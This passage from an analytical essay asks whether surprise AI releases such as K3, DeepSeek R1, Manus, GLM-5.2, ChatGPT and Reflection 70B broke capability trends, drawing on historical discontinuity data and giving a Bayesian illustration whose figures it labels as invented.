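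An invention's fame was a poor guide to whether it caused a jump. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an effective drug already existed. Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaging 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7 for other measures. This is a reason to be cautious about K3's first place on one web-design leaderboard, given that its overall score was close to Moonshot's earlier trend.

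The study included two AI trends, and neither had a jump equal to ten years' worth of progress. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the neural network boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in its competition's earlier results. But those results went back just two years, and a program can change a whole field without a ten-year jump in one contest's scores.

A threshold of ten years is also far too high for language models. Moonshot's models had been gaining about 13 points a year on Epoch's index, so a ten-year jump would be 130 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, are only 28 points apart. Applying the AI Impacts formula to K3's estimated score puts it about three weeks ahead of Moonshot's trend, a lead much smaller than the measurement error. The study is therefore more useful for its method and its warning about famous inventions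 than for its exact rates.

### Ten possible "DeepSeek moments"

AI releases are a closer comparison. In a post about K3 on his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz listed the ten releases since R1 that had come nearest to causing a similar shock.

| Release | Date | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | March 2025 | Large and growing revenue, using other companies' models |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | Much better than R1, but DeepSeek replaced it within three months |
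| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | The start of the series that led to K3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | The American frontier rose another eight points on Epoch's index by April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every CAISI test |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | A modest advance with few early downloads |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | About one point above K2 Thinking on Epoch's index |
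| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 11.7 million downloads in under four months |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | No market shock, and about eight months behind by CAISI's estimate |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | The strongest open-weight model until K3 came out a month later |

GPT-5 is on the list "in reverse" because many people had expected more from OpenAI's new model and took its launch as a sign that American progress was slowing. Later scores did not support that conclusion.

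Mowshowitz concluded that many of the ten were good models but "none fundamentally changed the game". He often argues against claims that China has caught up, and GLM-5.2 was only a month old when he wrote. On capability, though, test results mostly support his view. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it improved on DeepSeek V3.1 by less than two points on four of the eight benchmarks. Its largest gain was 14 points, on a cybersecurity test. A month after release, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age.

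R1-0528, DeepSeek's update of R1, was a much larger improvement. It solved 44.6% of SWE-bench Verified, against 25.4% for the original R1, and doubled R1's score on the security test Cybench. Yet mentions of DeepSeek on Bluesky stayed far below their January peak. The original R1 had reached people who knew nothing about DeepSeek, and by the time the update came out they had already formed an opinion.

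#### Manus and GLM-5.2

Manus is the hardest of the ten to classify. It is an AI agent for tasks such as building a website or turning financial data into a presentation. Butterfly Effect, a Chinese-founded start-up, released a preview in March 2025. Within days, Fortune had published *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead* (Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025), and invitation codes were reportedly selling for thousands of dollars. OODA Loop's *Manus probably isn't China's second 'DeepSeek moment'* pointed out that the company had not built the product entirely from scratch. Manus ran on models from outside suppliers such as Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI agent developer Manus* (2026). It therefore provided almost no evidence about the quality of Chinese models.

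Early users also had problems with Manus. By 20 March, *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025) cited its reliability problems as an example of how agents disappoint. A forecaster might reasonably have expected Manus to fade.

People who called Manus a second DeepSeek were wrong about the technology, but those who dismissed it for that reason missed a successful business. In December 2025 Manus announced annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million, and Meta agreed that month to buy the company for about $2 billion. China's government ordered the two companies to undo the deal in April 2026. Sacra, a research firm that studies private companies, estimated that Manus's annualized revenue had reached $450 million by June. In the autumn Manus resumed independent operations and raised more than $500 million, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500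 million after Meta deal was scrapped*.

The early praise for GLM-5.2 was closer to the truth. A news story in GDN Online reported that some experts were calling it a "mini DeepSeek moment" and that it ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter. In *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, Mowshowitz thought it was probably closer to the frontier than R1 had been. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but when CAISI tested that claim on PortBench, its secret programming benchmark, GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai's market value grew from $7 billion in January to $65 billion by mid-July. By then K3 had taken the lead among open-weight models, and by 18 August Z.ai was selling a successor, GLM-5.3, according to SemiAnalysis.

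#### What ten cases can show

If none of the ten releases broke the trend, the rate of breaks among such releases is probably low, but ten cases are too few to estimate it precisely. Even if each release had a 26% chance of breaking the trend, none of the ten would do so about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter. The cases are also not independent, because seven of them came from two companies.

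Looking for single breaks can also miss a large change that builds up slowly through a series of good, unsurprising models. The four leading American companies lost most of their share of OpenRouter's tokens in the first half of 2026, and nobody can attribute the loss to any one of these releases.

### ChatGPT and Reflection 70B

Mowshowitz's list begins after R1, so it leaves out ChatGPT, which changed AI's place in public life more than any other release. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Members of the team said in interviews published by MIT Technology Review in March 2023 that they had not expected it to take off. Jan Leike, one of the researchers, said that it was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and that developers had had paid access to similar ones for almost a year. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation and put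 it on a web page that anyone could use.

ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Benchmark scores would not have predicted this, since ChatGPT scored close to models already on sale. Similarly, AI Impacts found that penicillin was perhaps not much more effective against syphilis than the drug before it, but was far less unpleasant to take, so more people got treated.

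ChatGPT was used more widely than earlier trends suggested, although its capabilities followed the existing trend. Its makers underrated it because they compared it with their other models, which most of the public had never tried. Many AI researchers seem to have made the same mistake, given how much their forecasts changed over the following year.

Reflection 70B was overrated. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of the small American company HyperWrite, announced it as the best open-source model in the world. He said he had made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to notice and correct its own mistakes. The reported scores were very high for a model of that size, including 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researcher Hugh Zhang soon questioned that score, because probably more than 1% of GSM8K's official answers are wrong, so a model that always reasoned correctly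 should have scored lower.

Within days the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the published weights and found that they scored worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer said there had been a problem uploading the weights and offered testers a private version. That version did better, but some users found signs that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. In October Glaive, which had supplied the training data, blamed a bug in its testing code for some of the inflated scores. Neither Glaive nor anyone else reproduced all of the original results.

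Outsiders ran R1's weights from the first day and broadly confirmed DeepSeek's claims about its performance, a test that Reflection 70B had failed. This rules out a false announcement, which is a real possibility with an unknown developer. It does not show that R1 broke from the trend, because a model exactly on trend would pass the same check.

### How memory distorts the rate

Almost everyone remembers ChatGPT, but few people outside the field now remember Reflection 70B. Someone who thinks back on past AI surprises will therefore recall mostly ones that mattered and conclude that surprises usually matter.

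Invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose 200 notable models come out and ten of them, or 5%, change the trend. Eight of those ten make headlines, as do 32 of the other 190. Of the 40 releases in the news, 20% are real changes. A few years later, people remember all eight important ones but only four of the 32 false alarms, so 67% of the 12 surprises they can name were real changes. News coverage and memory alone have raised the apparent frequency from 5% to 67%.

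The early evidence is also subject to selection, because a release can draw attention for reasons other than the model's capability. Mowshowitz attributes the reaction to R1 to an unusual set of circumstances, including the misread training cost, a free app that let users watch the model reason, and its publication shortly before several American releases, when the comparison was most flattering. An equally good model without those advantages, such as Kimi k1.5, could come out on the same day and get little attention abroad.

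A more reliable way to estimate how often surprises mark a lasting change is to list them before knowing the outcomes. For example, a forecaster could record every release that reaches a set score on a chosen index, then check a year later whether the change lasted. The list would include dull releases as well as famous ones, so the resulting rate would not depend on which releases people remember.

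### Updating the probability: an illustration

Bayes' rule shows how far new evidence should move a starting probability, or prior. It is simplest with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The figures below are invented for illustration because nobody has measured these ratios for AI releases.

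A forecaster might start with a 5% prior that a surprise release is a trend break, which is odds of 1 to 19. The developer then publishes scores near the frontier. If 90% of real breaks would come with such scores, and so would 30% of other surprise releases, the scores are three times as likely with a real break. The odds become 3 to 19, so the forecaster should raise the estimate to 3/22, or about 14%, which means the release is still probably not a break.

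Next, independent testers run the model on held-out tasks and find that it scores well above the earlier trend. Suppose this happens for 80% of real breaks and 10% of other releases, a ratio of 8. The odds become 24 to 19, and the probability about 56%. The ratio of 8 applies only if the result is above the trend. If the testers only confirm that the developer reported its scores honestly, the ratio is much smaller, because ordinary models from honest developers would pass too.

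Multiplying 3 by 8 also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent among real breaks and among other releases. They probably are not, since a model that does well on secret programming tasks will usually do well on public ones. In the extreme case, every model that passes the held-out tests also has high headline scores. A release then has both for 80% of real breaks and 10% of other releases, so the combined ratio is 8 instead of 24, and the probability is 8/27, or about 30%. If the overlap is only partial, so that both happen for 76% of breaks and 6% of other releases, the probability is about 40%.

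The prior matters at least as much as the overlap:

| Prior | After headline scores | After both, independent | After both, complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 4% | 25% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 56% | 30% |
| 10% | 25% | 73% | 47% |
| 20% | 43% | 86% | 67% |

The smallest prior is Grace's average rate of large robust jumps. The 5% prior is close to her figure for trends that had at least one, but that is a weak reason to adopt it, since her jumps equaled a century of progress and her trends were unusually prone to jumps. Two careful people could start from priors of 1.4% and 20%, agree about every test result, and end up at 25% and 86%. Much of the disagreement after a surprise release could come from unstated differences in priors.

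It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. The ten releases on Mowshowitz's list are there because they had already attracted attention, in most cases with strong scores. Anyone who takes a prior from that list has already accounted for the headlines and should not multiply by 3 again.

If headline scores are high but the model does not beat the trend on held-out tests, the 5% prior falls to about 3%, with or without the overlap. K3 is closer to this case than to a confirmed break, because its launch scores were excellent but its overall score was close to Moonshot's earlier trend.
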